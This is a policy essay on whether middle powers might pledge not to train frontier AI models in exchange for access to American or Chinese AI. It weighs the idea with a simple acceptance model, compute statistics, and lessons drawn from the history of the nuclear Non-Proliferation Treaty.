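The project would still depend at first on the United States for about three million advanced Nvidia chips and for coding agents, AI systems that already write much of the software in frontier laboratories. The US government could block access to both, so Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the lithography machines and raw materials that American chip companies need. He admits that this is a risky use of the coalition's best leverage, which it could otherwise use to bargain for access.

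He thinks a cheaper model that stayed a few months behind the leaders would not solve the problem. If the United States restricts its best systems, followers will find them hard to copy, and being second will help them little. If it doesn't restrict them, a country would do better to import them.

Leicht presents the project as either a serious plan or a demonstration that independence is impractical, and writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen." In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded on 19 June, he said he would prefer middle powers to become indispensable to an American-led supply chain. They could, for instance, make chip components or robots, or test and manufacture medicines that AI helps discover. He kept the joint model as a fallback and expected its price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

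His preference is close to what he argued in February, before the cut-off. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that follows this advice gives up little by promising not to train frontier models, since it had no plans to do so. But if the supplier breaks its word, the promise also rules out the country's fallback of training its own. Leicht's reasons for building are therefore also reasons not to sign such a promise.

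Others would use a coalition to bargain for access before spending so much. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers pool their leverage over the AI industry. Success would save them $500 billion, and failure would at least show cheaply whether the coalition could hold together. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests they be willing to turn to China if the United States offers too little. In both plans, the middle powers would trade continued supplies or political support for access, and would keep their freedom to build.

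### The questions on which the four views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether people have a right to benefit from inventions made elsewhere. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence could help to settle:

1. Which states could reach the frontier, and what would each accept for staying away from it? The trade needs rivals that are close enough to matter and willing to make a deal. Supporters of control expect nearly every state to follow the United States and China.
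2. Did the promise of civilian help persuade countries to give up nuclear weapons? If alliances and threats did most of the work, the nuclear record supports control more than trade.
3. Did civilian nuclear aid help its recipients towards a bomb? If it did, shared AI might likewise help a member prepare for breakout, the open or secret pursuit of what it promised to forgo.
4. Can a supplier offer something valuable without also giving away the means to build dangerous systems? Both the trade and the duty to share become much harder to defend if it can't.
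5. Can any arrangement make a promise of continued access believable? The case for building at home is strongest if none can.
6. How much more useful are the best models than cheap or freely downloadable ones? If this gap, the frontier premium, is small, a supplier has little to sell and a middle power has less reason to spend $500 billion.
7. When countries have received advanced chips under recent deals, did they accept real limits in return and keep to them?
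8. Have payments and sharing schemes in other treaties persuaded reluctant states to join, and did the richer members pay what they had promised?
9. Do poorer countries mainly lack models, or do they lack electricity, internet connections and skills? If the latter, access to a model is weak payment for restraint and does little to fulfil a duty to share.
10. Will states stay in a two-tier regime, which permits some members what it forbids to others, if they think it unfair? The trade needs them to stay willingly, while supporters of control would rely more on the cost of leaving.

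## Which states would be asked to hold back, and why they might agree

If the United States or China promised to stay out of frontier AI development, it would give up an industry it already has. Most other governments would be giving up something they could not build anyway. The states in between are harder to judge because each has some, but not all, of the developers, chips and money that a frontier programme needs.

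| Group | States | What a pledge would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, China | Programmes already at or near the frontier |
| Possible entrants | France, United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, India, United Arab Emirates (UAE), Canada | The option of reaching the frontier later, alone or with partners |
| Suppliers of key equipment | Netherlands, Taiwan | Little as developers, but lost sales if they must also limit exports |
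| Most other states | Kazakhstan and Kenya, for example | Little today, more if training becomes much cheaper |

### How far each group is from the frontier

The gap between the leaders and everyone else is widest in computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows a similar pattern in notable models, with 50 from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea had five, four of them from LG AI Research, and Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, partly for their historical importance or citations, so the count is a better guide to activity than to closeness to the frontier.

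France has the strongest developer among the possible entrants. Its start-up Mistral released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Other countries are planning large data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects totalling 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.6 in Canada. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive places to build, in a model where the speed of getting a site running matters most.

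Saudi Arabia and Brazil could also count as possible entrants if they complete the projects they have announced. Those projects may never open, though, and a state that hosts a data centre may not control it. Five American companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Britain and Japan have a weaker claim on compute alone, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that both had become marginal as hosts of AI supercomputers, but developers there can still rent machines abroad.

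The Netherlands and Taiwan have no leading AI developer, but they would be asked to ensure that Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips go only to approved buyers. They would probably want compensation for the sales they lost by enforcing the bargain. They could also threaten to restrict exports more widely. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that middle powers that expect to lose from AI might try to slow it down, and calls controls on ASML's machines an appealing "desperation move" even if they hurt Dutch or European economic interests. South Korea and Japan control similar bottlenecks, so they could bargain both as possible developers and as suppliers.

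The remaining states would give up little by signing a pledge now, but they could give up more later. Training keeps getting more efficient, so a country that signs a permanent pledge may renounce training that it could afford in ten years. A fixed term, like the 25 years in the original NPT, would limit this sacrifice.

### The acceptance condition

A government deciding whether to sign has to compare the promised benefits with what it could get by building its own frontier model or by doing neither. It should join if

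p × A + S > the larger of (q × F − C) and O

where all the values are on one common scale and

- A is the value of the promised access, and p is the chance that the supplier delivers it
- S is the security the state gains because others hold back
- F is the value of having its own frontier capability, q is the chance that its programme succeeds, and C is the programme's cost
- O is the value of what it can obtain without making any pledge.

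To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that access is worth 100 (A = 100) and others' restraint adds nothing (S = 0). The state has a one-in-ten chance of building a frontier capability worth 1,000, at a cost of 50. Trying to build is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 50 = 50. If the state could get 60 without a pledge, that is its best alternative (O = 60), and it should join only if p is above 0.6. Better free models or a generous offer from a rival supplier might raise O to 90, and the supplier's promise would then have to be more than 90 percent reliable.

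The result is highly sensitive to q. At a 15 percent chance of success, trying to build is worth 100, the same as perfectly reliable access. At 20 percent it is worth 150, so a state would reject even a perfectly reliable promise of access unless other states' restraint added more than 50 to the value of the deal. Two ministers who disagree by only a few percentage points about their country's chance of success could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same offer.

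Governments also disagree about F. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in artificial general intelligence that becomes lasting because the gains from using AI pay for still better AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* similarly forecasts that the leader's advantage will keep growing once AI has automated most AI research. A government that accepts these forecasts will put F so high that even a slim chance of success seems worth pursuing. A government that expects followers to catch up cheaply will put F much lower and see holding back as a smaller sacrifice.

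S is easy to overestimate. In the simplest trade, the supplier continues its frontier development, so a recipient gains security only from the restraint of other recipients. It would have most of that security without signing, unless its refusal caused others to refuse. S should therefore include only the restraint that depends on the recipient's own signature. That amount is close to zero for a small country, but it could be large for the United States or China, since neither is likely to stop unless the other does.

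The states that would hold back in return for the smallest benefits are therefore mostly those whose restraint matters least to the supplier, as Stafford and Trager's model also suggests. A supplier might still offer these states benefits to win influence, or in return for keeping unregulated data centres off their territory or supporting export controls.

### What states can get without a pledge

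Many governments can already get AI without promising restraint. Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make his country a founding member of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organisation. Business Standard also reports that Humain, a Saudi company, built a platform on an open Chinese model even though Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's chips.

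Countries can also offer something other than restraint in exchange for access. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed that middle powers host data centres for American developers in return for access equal to that of the US commercial market. He thinks a country that could build a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would be well placed to make such a deal. Britain has offered expertise. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and in April published an evaluation of its performance in simulated cyberattacks. A state with assets like these has a higher O and less reason to pledge restraint as well.

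*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI's benefits widely and quickly. In the condition above, O would then move closer to A, and the supplier would be offering the recipient little that it could not buy.

The condition assumes that a joining state gives up O. If the state could instead fall back on O whenever the supplier broke its promise, joining would be worth p × A + (1 − p) × O + S. With the original numbers and only a 10 percent chance that the supplier keeps its promise, joining would be worth 10 + 54 = 64, compared with 60 for staying out. A state with poor prospects of building its own model would then have little to lose by signing.

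The terms of the deal would determine whether members could still turn to China for AI. The US State Department says countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively taking part in initiatives with a competing vision. If Washington attached the same condition to a nonproliferation bargain, members would lose their Chinese alternative and would need a much more reliable promise in return. A non-exclusive deal would be easier for them to accept, but also easier to leave.

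A detailed offer to a state such as France or South Korea would test this reasoning better than more cost estimates. The government's reply, and the guarantees it asked for, would show how it judged its own prospects and the supplier's promise.

### Four possible worlds

The value of the offer also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy (Carnegie Endowment, 28 October 2026), sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, which is how far the best models surpass cheap ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four worlds, named "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The paper uses this matrix to help middle powers choose a national strategy, but the same two variables affect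 every term in the acceptance condition.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and developers learn to block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its gap with China grows rapidly. For most countries, A would be very high, while O and q would be low. These countries would find the offer extremely attractive if they could trust it.

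Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect the United States to have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict its best systems in this scenario, and they see the temporary restrictions of June 2026 as the start of such a regime. So p would fall just as A rose. Like Leicht, they advise some middle powers to seek leverage in the AI supply chain.

The trade would work better if the premium were large and progress were slow. Access would still be worth much more than the alternatives, and the supplier might keep its promise for longer because it would have fewer sudden leaps in dangerous capability to worry about. But a slow-moving leader is easier to catch, and the strongest potential entrants might prefer to try. This combination may also be less likely than Chokepoint World because, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors note, progress that depends on huge amounts of compute could produce both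 speed and a large lead.

If the premium is small, access adds little to what a country can get elsewhere, however fast AI progresses. Having its own frontier model is also worth less to the country, so it gives up little by pledging to hold back and gets little in return. States might still want an agreement for security reasons, especially if progress is fast and cheap models soon gain dangerous capabilities. But they would mainly want the leading developers to hold back, and a promise of access would not secure that restraint.

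### China as target, supplier or co-sponsor

An American-led bargain would gain most from restraining China, the only state close behind the United States. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese model in March 2026, although American companies have released newer models since. China's main weakness is chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

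Estimates of how much compute China has vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's compute by another Epoch AI estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent calculations that both arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, but with confidence only to within a factor of ten. American negotiators would therefore have a poor idea of China's chance of success, and so of what it might accept in return for holding back.

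Whatever the exact figure, China resembles the state with the 20 percent chance in the example, for which even guaranteed access was not enough. Its public statements also make it an unlikely candidate for such a bargain. Beijing accuses the United States of pursuing an AI monopoly, and its embassy in Washington has said that "AI should not be owned by major countries." A promise to stay behind American developers would help create the monopoly it objects to.

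China already supplies AI to other countries, which gives their governments an alternative to an American offer. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Xi Jinping called on China to help the Global South improve its technological capabilities. The World AI Cooperation Organisation has 29 founding members, including Pakistan and Russia. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, has found Chinese state grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Business Standard that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has a powerful network of allies.

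As a co-sponsor, China would play the role the Soviet Union played in the NPT, and O would fall almost everywhere because no rival supplier would offer easier terms. But a pact that let both leading states continue while others stopped would be hard to reconcile with the embassy's statement about major countries owning AI. An agreement that also limited those two states would fit Chinese statements better and could give each of them a large S.

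The two governments have shown small signs of interest in cooperation. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, they said they would reopen AI safety talks paused since 2024, according to Chatham House. The Chinese embassy has since said that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other." Neither statement is an offer to limit frontier training. An American proposal for equal, verified limits would test whether China wants to be a co-sponsor, because Beijing would have to say what it would itself give up.

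## What the nuclear treaty's promises achieved

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the number of countries with nuclear weapons could rise steeply within a decade. Nine countries have them today, although at least 40 could have built them fairly quickly, according to a 2004 UN report. Stafford and Trager attribute this restraint partly to the NPT, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for not building weapons. But the governments that offered help also threatened sanctions and defended allies, and many countries may never have wanted the bomb. The low number of nuclear states is therefore weak evidence that the help persuaded countries not to build weapons.

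### Who asked for civilian help

The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted a narrower treaty. By the end of 1966 they had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it, but had hardly discussed what those countries would receive. Non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies replied that they could not accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states without getting something in return. In September 1967 Mexico proposed that states with advanced civilian nuclear technology be obliged to help others acquire it. The superpowers put a version of this duty into their draft in January 1968 and widened it in May to cover equipment and materials. The UN General Assembly approved the text in June.

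West Germany, Italy and Japan were less interested in help, since they already had nuclear industries. They feared that inspectors would pass on industrial secrets, that suppliers would use the treaty as an excuse to withhold fuel, and that American and Soviet firms would gain an advantage because inspectors would not visit their plants. West Germany and Italy also wanted to leave inspections to Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. Even so, West Germany and Italy ratified only in 1975 and Japan in 1976, after they had settled the terms of inspection.

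Negotiators of an AI bargain would probably face the same two sets of demands. Kenya might ask for computing capacity and training. South Korea or Japan would more likely ask for protection of their companies' methods and for inspections of American and Chinese data centres as well as their own.

Stafford and Trager conclude from this history that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning support for the treaty. The historian Dane Swango, whose 2014 study they discuss, denies that the NPT was a technology bargain. He points out that in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping the states that joined, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed out. States that could get the technology without joining had no reason to give up weapons for it.

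The promise may still have made the treaty easier for governments to defend at home. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, so access to nuclear technology depended more on joining. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist whose 2020 research Stafford and Trager cite, found that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some states to join the NPT under these conditions. An AI supplier would similarly need to make access conditional on joining an agreement.

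### Pressure, protection and superpower collusion

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the superpowers acted like a cartel. Each wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but neither wanted to bear the burden of enforcement alone while the other used the opportunity to win friends. They therefore worked together to coerce the states that resisted. This was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. Coe and Vaynman support the argument with the history of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

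In this account, benefits and threats depend on each other because benefits keep the number of resisting states small and threats deal with the few that remain. By the same logic, an AI bargain would be much harder to enforce if China and the United States each courted the states that the other was trying to restrain.

Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble that nuclear-armed France and China caused within their alliances. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of responses to recent nuclear research. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the approach of nuclear parity, which forced the superpowers to stabilise Europe.

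In a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions deters states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The states that do start them are mostly those with little to lose from a break with Washington, and sanctions against them usually fail. Counting only imposed sanctions misses the states that were deterred, so it makes the policy look less effective than it is.

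Civilian help can add to this pressure. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller argues that a nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. A supplier can withhold fuel that a country needs for its reactors. Hosted access to AI could give a supplier similar leverage over a country whose hospitals, companies and ministries rely on it.

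Gibbons gives a larger role to American diplomacy. In *The Hegemon's Toolkit* (2022), she argues that Washington used persuasion, rewards and pressure to bring states into nonproliferation agreements, and that the states most closely tied to the American-led order joined most readily. *A subtle call to greatness* similarly attributes the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 to American dominance after the Cold War. During the Cold War, states that refused to join could play one superpower against the other. That became harder afterwards, and the United States could entrench a treaty that many governments considered unjust.

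A protected ally may also decide that it doesn't need a bomb. Lanoszka (2018) studied West Germany, Japan and South Korea, among other cases, in *Atomic assurance* and found that alliances are better at preventing a weapons programme from starting than at ending one, and that American troops stationed nearby help make a security guarantee believable. When an ally did reverse course, its economic or technological dependence on the United States mattered more than the alliance itself. No AI proposal yet offers similar protection, such as a promise to defend a member against an adversary that uses AI the member has agreed not to build.

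South Korea's decision not to buy a plutonium extraction plant shows how hard it is to isolate one cause of restraint. In the mid-1970s its government was negotiating to buy the plant from France, while American officials could threaten its reactor financing and its alliance with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French plant the following year. It kept its reactors and the American troops stationed there, so an observer could see the outcome as either a reward for compliance or surrender to a threat.

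These tools may be weakening. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective, and a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute blames renewed rivalry among the nuclear powers. Competition between suppliers can also weaken these tools. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder for buyers.

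### Does membership reduce weapons pursuit?

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review by the Washington research institute CSIS, covers 13 statistical studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS regards a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the most credible attempt to measure the treaty's effect.

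Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate case. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, then matched members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures and compared their behaviour. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. If these were the chances of starting a programme and stayed constant, about 11 percent of members and 50 percent of non-members would start one within ten years.

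The matching is necessary because governments choose whether to join. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons, while each of the other 20 has a 10 percent chance of seeking them in any year. All 80 uninterested countries join a treaty, along with 5 of the others. On average, about 0.6 percent of members and 10 percent of non-members will then seek weapons each year, even if the treaty has no effect.

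Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* shows this kind of sorting in regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. Among the 109 states eligible to join, those involved in military conflicts or with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify. These states also have more reason or ability to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching reduces this problem but can't remove it, because governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. An unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, according to CSIS, though a smaller one could still exaggerate the treaty's effect. Their estimate also combines the effects of everything that comes with membership, including inspections, the threat of punishment and the restraint of neighbours, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would not show how much came from civilian help.

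CSIS also describes how a promise that was easy to make can restrain a later government. A government that doesn't want the bomb joins the treaty, and a successor that does want it regrets the decision. The successor may stay in anyway, because expelling inspectors would reveal its plans and invite sanctions or attack. An AI pledge that is easy to make now might likewise restrain a more ambitious government in twenty years. This would depend on inspections, since a state can break its pledge in secret if nobody is watching its data centres.

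### States that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty because they wanted security that reactors could not provide. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Pakistan sought to match India, and Israel's leaders saw the bomb as protection against larger hostile neighbours. The treaty recognised only countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so all three could have joined only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

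After the United States failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from developing nuclear weapons, it pressed them to keep the weapons hidden and untested, the political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller found in work reviewed in Maddux's collection. It also relaxed its demands when it needed a partner. In the same collection, the historian Hal Brands quotes Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying of Pakistan's programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being."

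India has always refused to join the NPT, but it eventually gained access to civilian nuclear trade while keeping its weapons. After its 1974 nuclear explosion, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to require inspections of all of a customer's nuclear activities. India openly tested weapons in 1998. But in 2005 the United States offered it civilian nuclear cooperation, and on 6 September 2008 the suppliers exempted it from their inspection rule. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its voluntary halt to testing. Pakistan wanted the same treatment but did not get it.

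Supporters of the exemption could point to the additional Indian reactors under inspection. But the exemption made the sacrifice of countries that had given up weapons to obtain civilian trade seem less worthwhile. The different treatment of India and Pakistan also suggests that suppliers reward a holdout more for its size and usefulness as a partner than for good behaviour.

An AI bargain would probably fail to attract the same kind of state, one with a dangerous rival and a realistic chance of building its own frontier model. Such a state could also expect better terms later if it became an important market or ally. This expectation raises O, the value of staying out in the acceptance condition. Suppliers could promise members never to give holdouts the same access, but they might break that promise for the same reasons they exempted India.

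### States that cheated as members

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and later ran a secret weapons programme, which it expanded after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The inspectors checked only the material and sites that Iraq declared. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex they visited regularly. They learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

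The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to Gibbons (2021), the United States and its allies have made the protocol a condition of most nuclear trade. Gibbons cites Russia's trade policies as a sign that it supports inspections less strongly. A supplier that doesn't require the protocol can win customers who dislike intrusive inspection.

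Libya joined the treaty in 1975 and later bought centrifuge parts and a nuclear weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, it agreed to dismantle its nuclear weapons programme in return for an end to its isolation. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

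*The art of coercion* (Pauly, 2025) argues that a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it. Gaddafi's fate in Libya made that harder to believe for any leader asked to disarm. Pauly (2021) found that ambiguity can help, because a government caught cheating is more willing to comply if it can deny having cheated. An AI developer that exceeded a training limit might call the run a test or an accounting error. Accepting that excuse could bring the developer back into compliance, but it would leave other members of the agreement unsure what had happened.

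No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Iraq and Libya show that war, intelligence and outside pressure contributed to this record, and that civilian benefits alone did not keep every member in compliance. Iraq exploited inspectors' focus on declared sites, and an AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

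### North Korea and the use of Article X

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union offered it power reactors. The Soviet Union collapsed without delivering them. IAEA inspectors later found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

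In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium reactors and related plants. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. This was the closest any nuclear bargain came to direct payment for stopping a dangerous programme. The freeze at the declared plants held for eight years, but work on the new reactors fell far behind, and builders poured the first one's foundations only in August 2002. The oil often arrived late.

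In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to the bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea restarted its plants, expelled inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed that it owed only one more day of notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The consortium responsible for the reactors abandoned them a few months before North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

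Each side could say the other had broken its promise first. The freeze shows that benefits, together with the serious threat of war in 1994, could halt a visible programme for years. It doesn't show what would have happened if the suppliers had delivered on time, since North Korea had begun looking for another way to build a bomb while the deal was in force.

Article X gave the other parties little protection. The UN Security Council took no formal action when North Korea withdrew in 2003, and imposed broad sanctions only after it tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea kept the reactors, plutonium and trained staff it had acquired as a member. Scher and colleagues would make a departing state surrender its large AI clusters, but nobody can take back what its engineers have learned. Delivering benefits in small stages would also help, because each side would have less to lose if the other stopped.

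### Iran's bargain and its collapse

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and built much of its enrichment programme as a member, partly in secret. In 2015 it accepted additional limits in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to reduce its uranium stockpile, accept more intrusive inspections and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the 90 percent used in weapons. In return, the other parties lifted many sanctions.

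The exchange worked while both sides kept to it. Reza Najafi, Iran's representative at the IAEA, counts 16 consecutive agency reports that confirmed Iran's compliance, according to Báo Mới's *Vì sao IAEA không thể tiếp cận các cơ sở hạt nhân*. He says inspectors spent 3,000 days a year in the country and placed about 2,000 seals on its nuclear material and equipment. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

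This sequence is unusually informative because the benefits ended while the threats grew. Iran then abandoned its additional limits, so coercion alone had not sustained them. But it stayed in the NPT and continued to say it did not want a bomb. The sanctions relief seems to have secured specific, verifiable restraint, although sanctions had also helped bring Iran to the negotiations.

Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors lost access to the main sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In September the IAEA's governing board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that declared nuclear material had been diverted, according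 to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

Iran was still a member of the treaty at the start of December 2026, but withdrawal had become a serious possibility. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawing (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran*, 2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said legislators had drafted withdrawal bills and would pass them if the state's leaders decided to leave (TASS, *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

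Iranian politicians disagree about what leaving the treaty would achieve. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that the hardline Paydari Front attacked the treaty's division between haves and have-nots and argued that Iran needed a nuclear deterrent. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliamentary committee, warned that withdrawal would suggest Iran was moving towards nuclear weapons and help its opponents organise against it.

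Other politicians have left room for a new bargain. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was ready to give up its 60 percent uranium, according to 72news.ru's *Генсек ООН выступил за право Ирана на мирное обогащение урана* (2026). In the same article, UN Secretary-General António Guterres says Iran should be able to enrich to about 3 percent for civilian use under reliable verification. He attributed that level to the NPT, but the treaty sets no enrichment limit. The lack of a limit has let Iran insist on a right to enrich while its opponents treat enrichment as preparation for a bomb. An AI agreement that protected "peaceful" training without defining it would invite a similar dispute.

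Inspections have become part of the conflict. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again refused to give inspectors access until the IAEA condemned the attacks. Tehran has also accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing sensitive information about its facilities to Israel and the United States. Whether or not that accusation is true, a government considering a registry of its AI data centres would have reason to ask who else might use the list. Such a government would care a great deal about Scher and colleagues' promise that declared chips would be safe from attack.

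### States that gave weapons up, and Egypt

South Africa built six nuclear bombs outside the treaty. It dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, as Cuban troops left nearby Angola and the government prepared to end white minority rule. Membership opened the way to normal nuclear trade. But the threat that had justified the bombs had also faded, and the outgoing government may not have wanted its successors to inherit them. The case is therefore weak evidence that offering benefits can secure restraint from a state that still feels threatened.

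Ukraine received much more explicit compensation. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of their launch codes. Under a January 1994 deal with Russia and the United States, Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads in the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost. Matching the deliveries let each side stop if the other failed to deliver.

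Ukraine received the civilian nuclear fuel it was promised. In December 1994 it also received a written promise that Britain, Russia and the United States would respect its borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Governments considering an AI bargain are likely to remember the broken promise more clearly than the fuel deliveries.

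Stafford and Trager cite Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civilian nuclear assistance helped to persuade. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but delayed ratification because Israel had not joined. It ratified in 1981, when it wanted foreign reactors for its electricity programme. It shelved those plans after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and did not begin building its first power reactor until 2022. The prospect of help may explain when Egypt ratified, but it does not explain well why Egypt showed restraint for four decades without getting a power reactor. Peace with Israel and large amounts of American military aid are more likely reasons.

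### Evidence that would separate inducement from coercion

Governments rarely face a reward or a threat on its own, and withdrawing a benefit can serve as a sanction. Three kinds of evidence would still help distinguish rewards from threats.

| Evidence | Supports inducement if | Supports coercion if |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet papers from states that dropped weapons plans | Ministers discussed reactors, fuel and aid | Ministers discussed sanctions and lost protection |
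| Members whose promised reactors never arrived, through no fault of their own | They resumed weapons work more often than members whose reactors arrived | Delivery made little difference, while changes in threats did |
| States outside the treaty when suppliers made membership a condition of help | Those planning reactors joined first | Those most exposed to American sanctions joined first |

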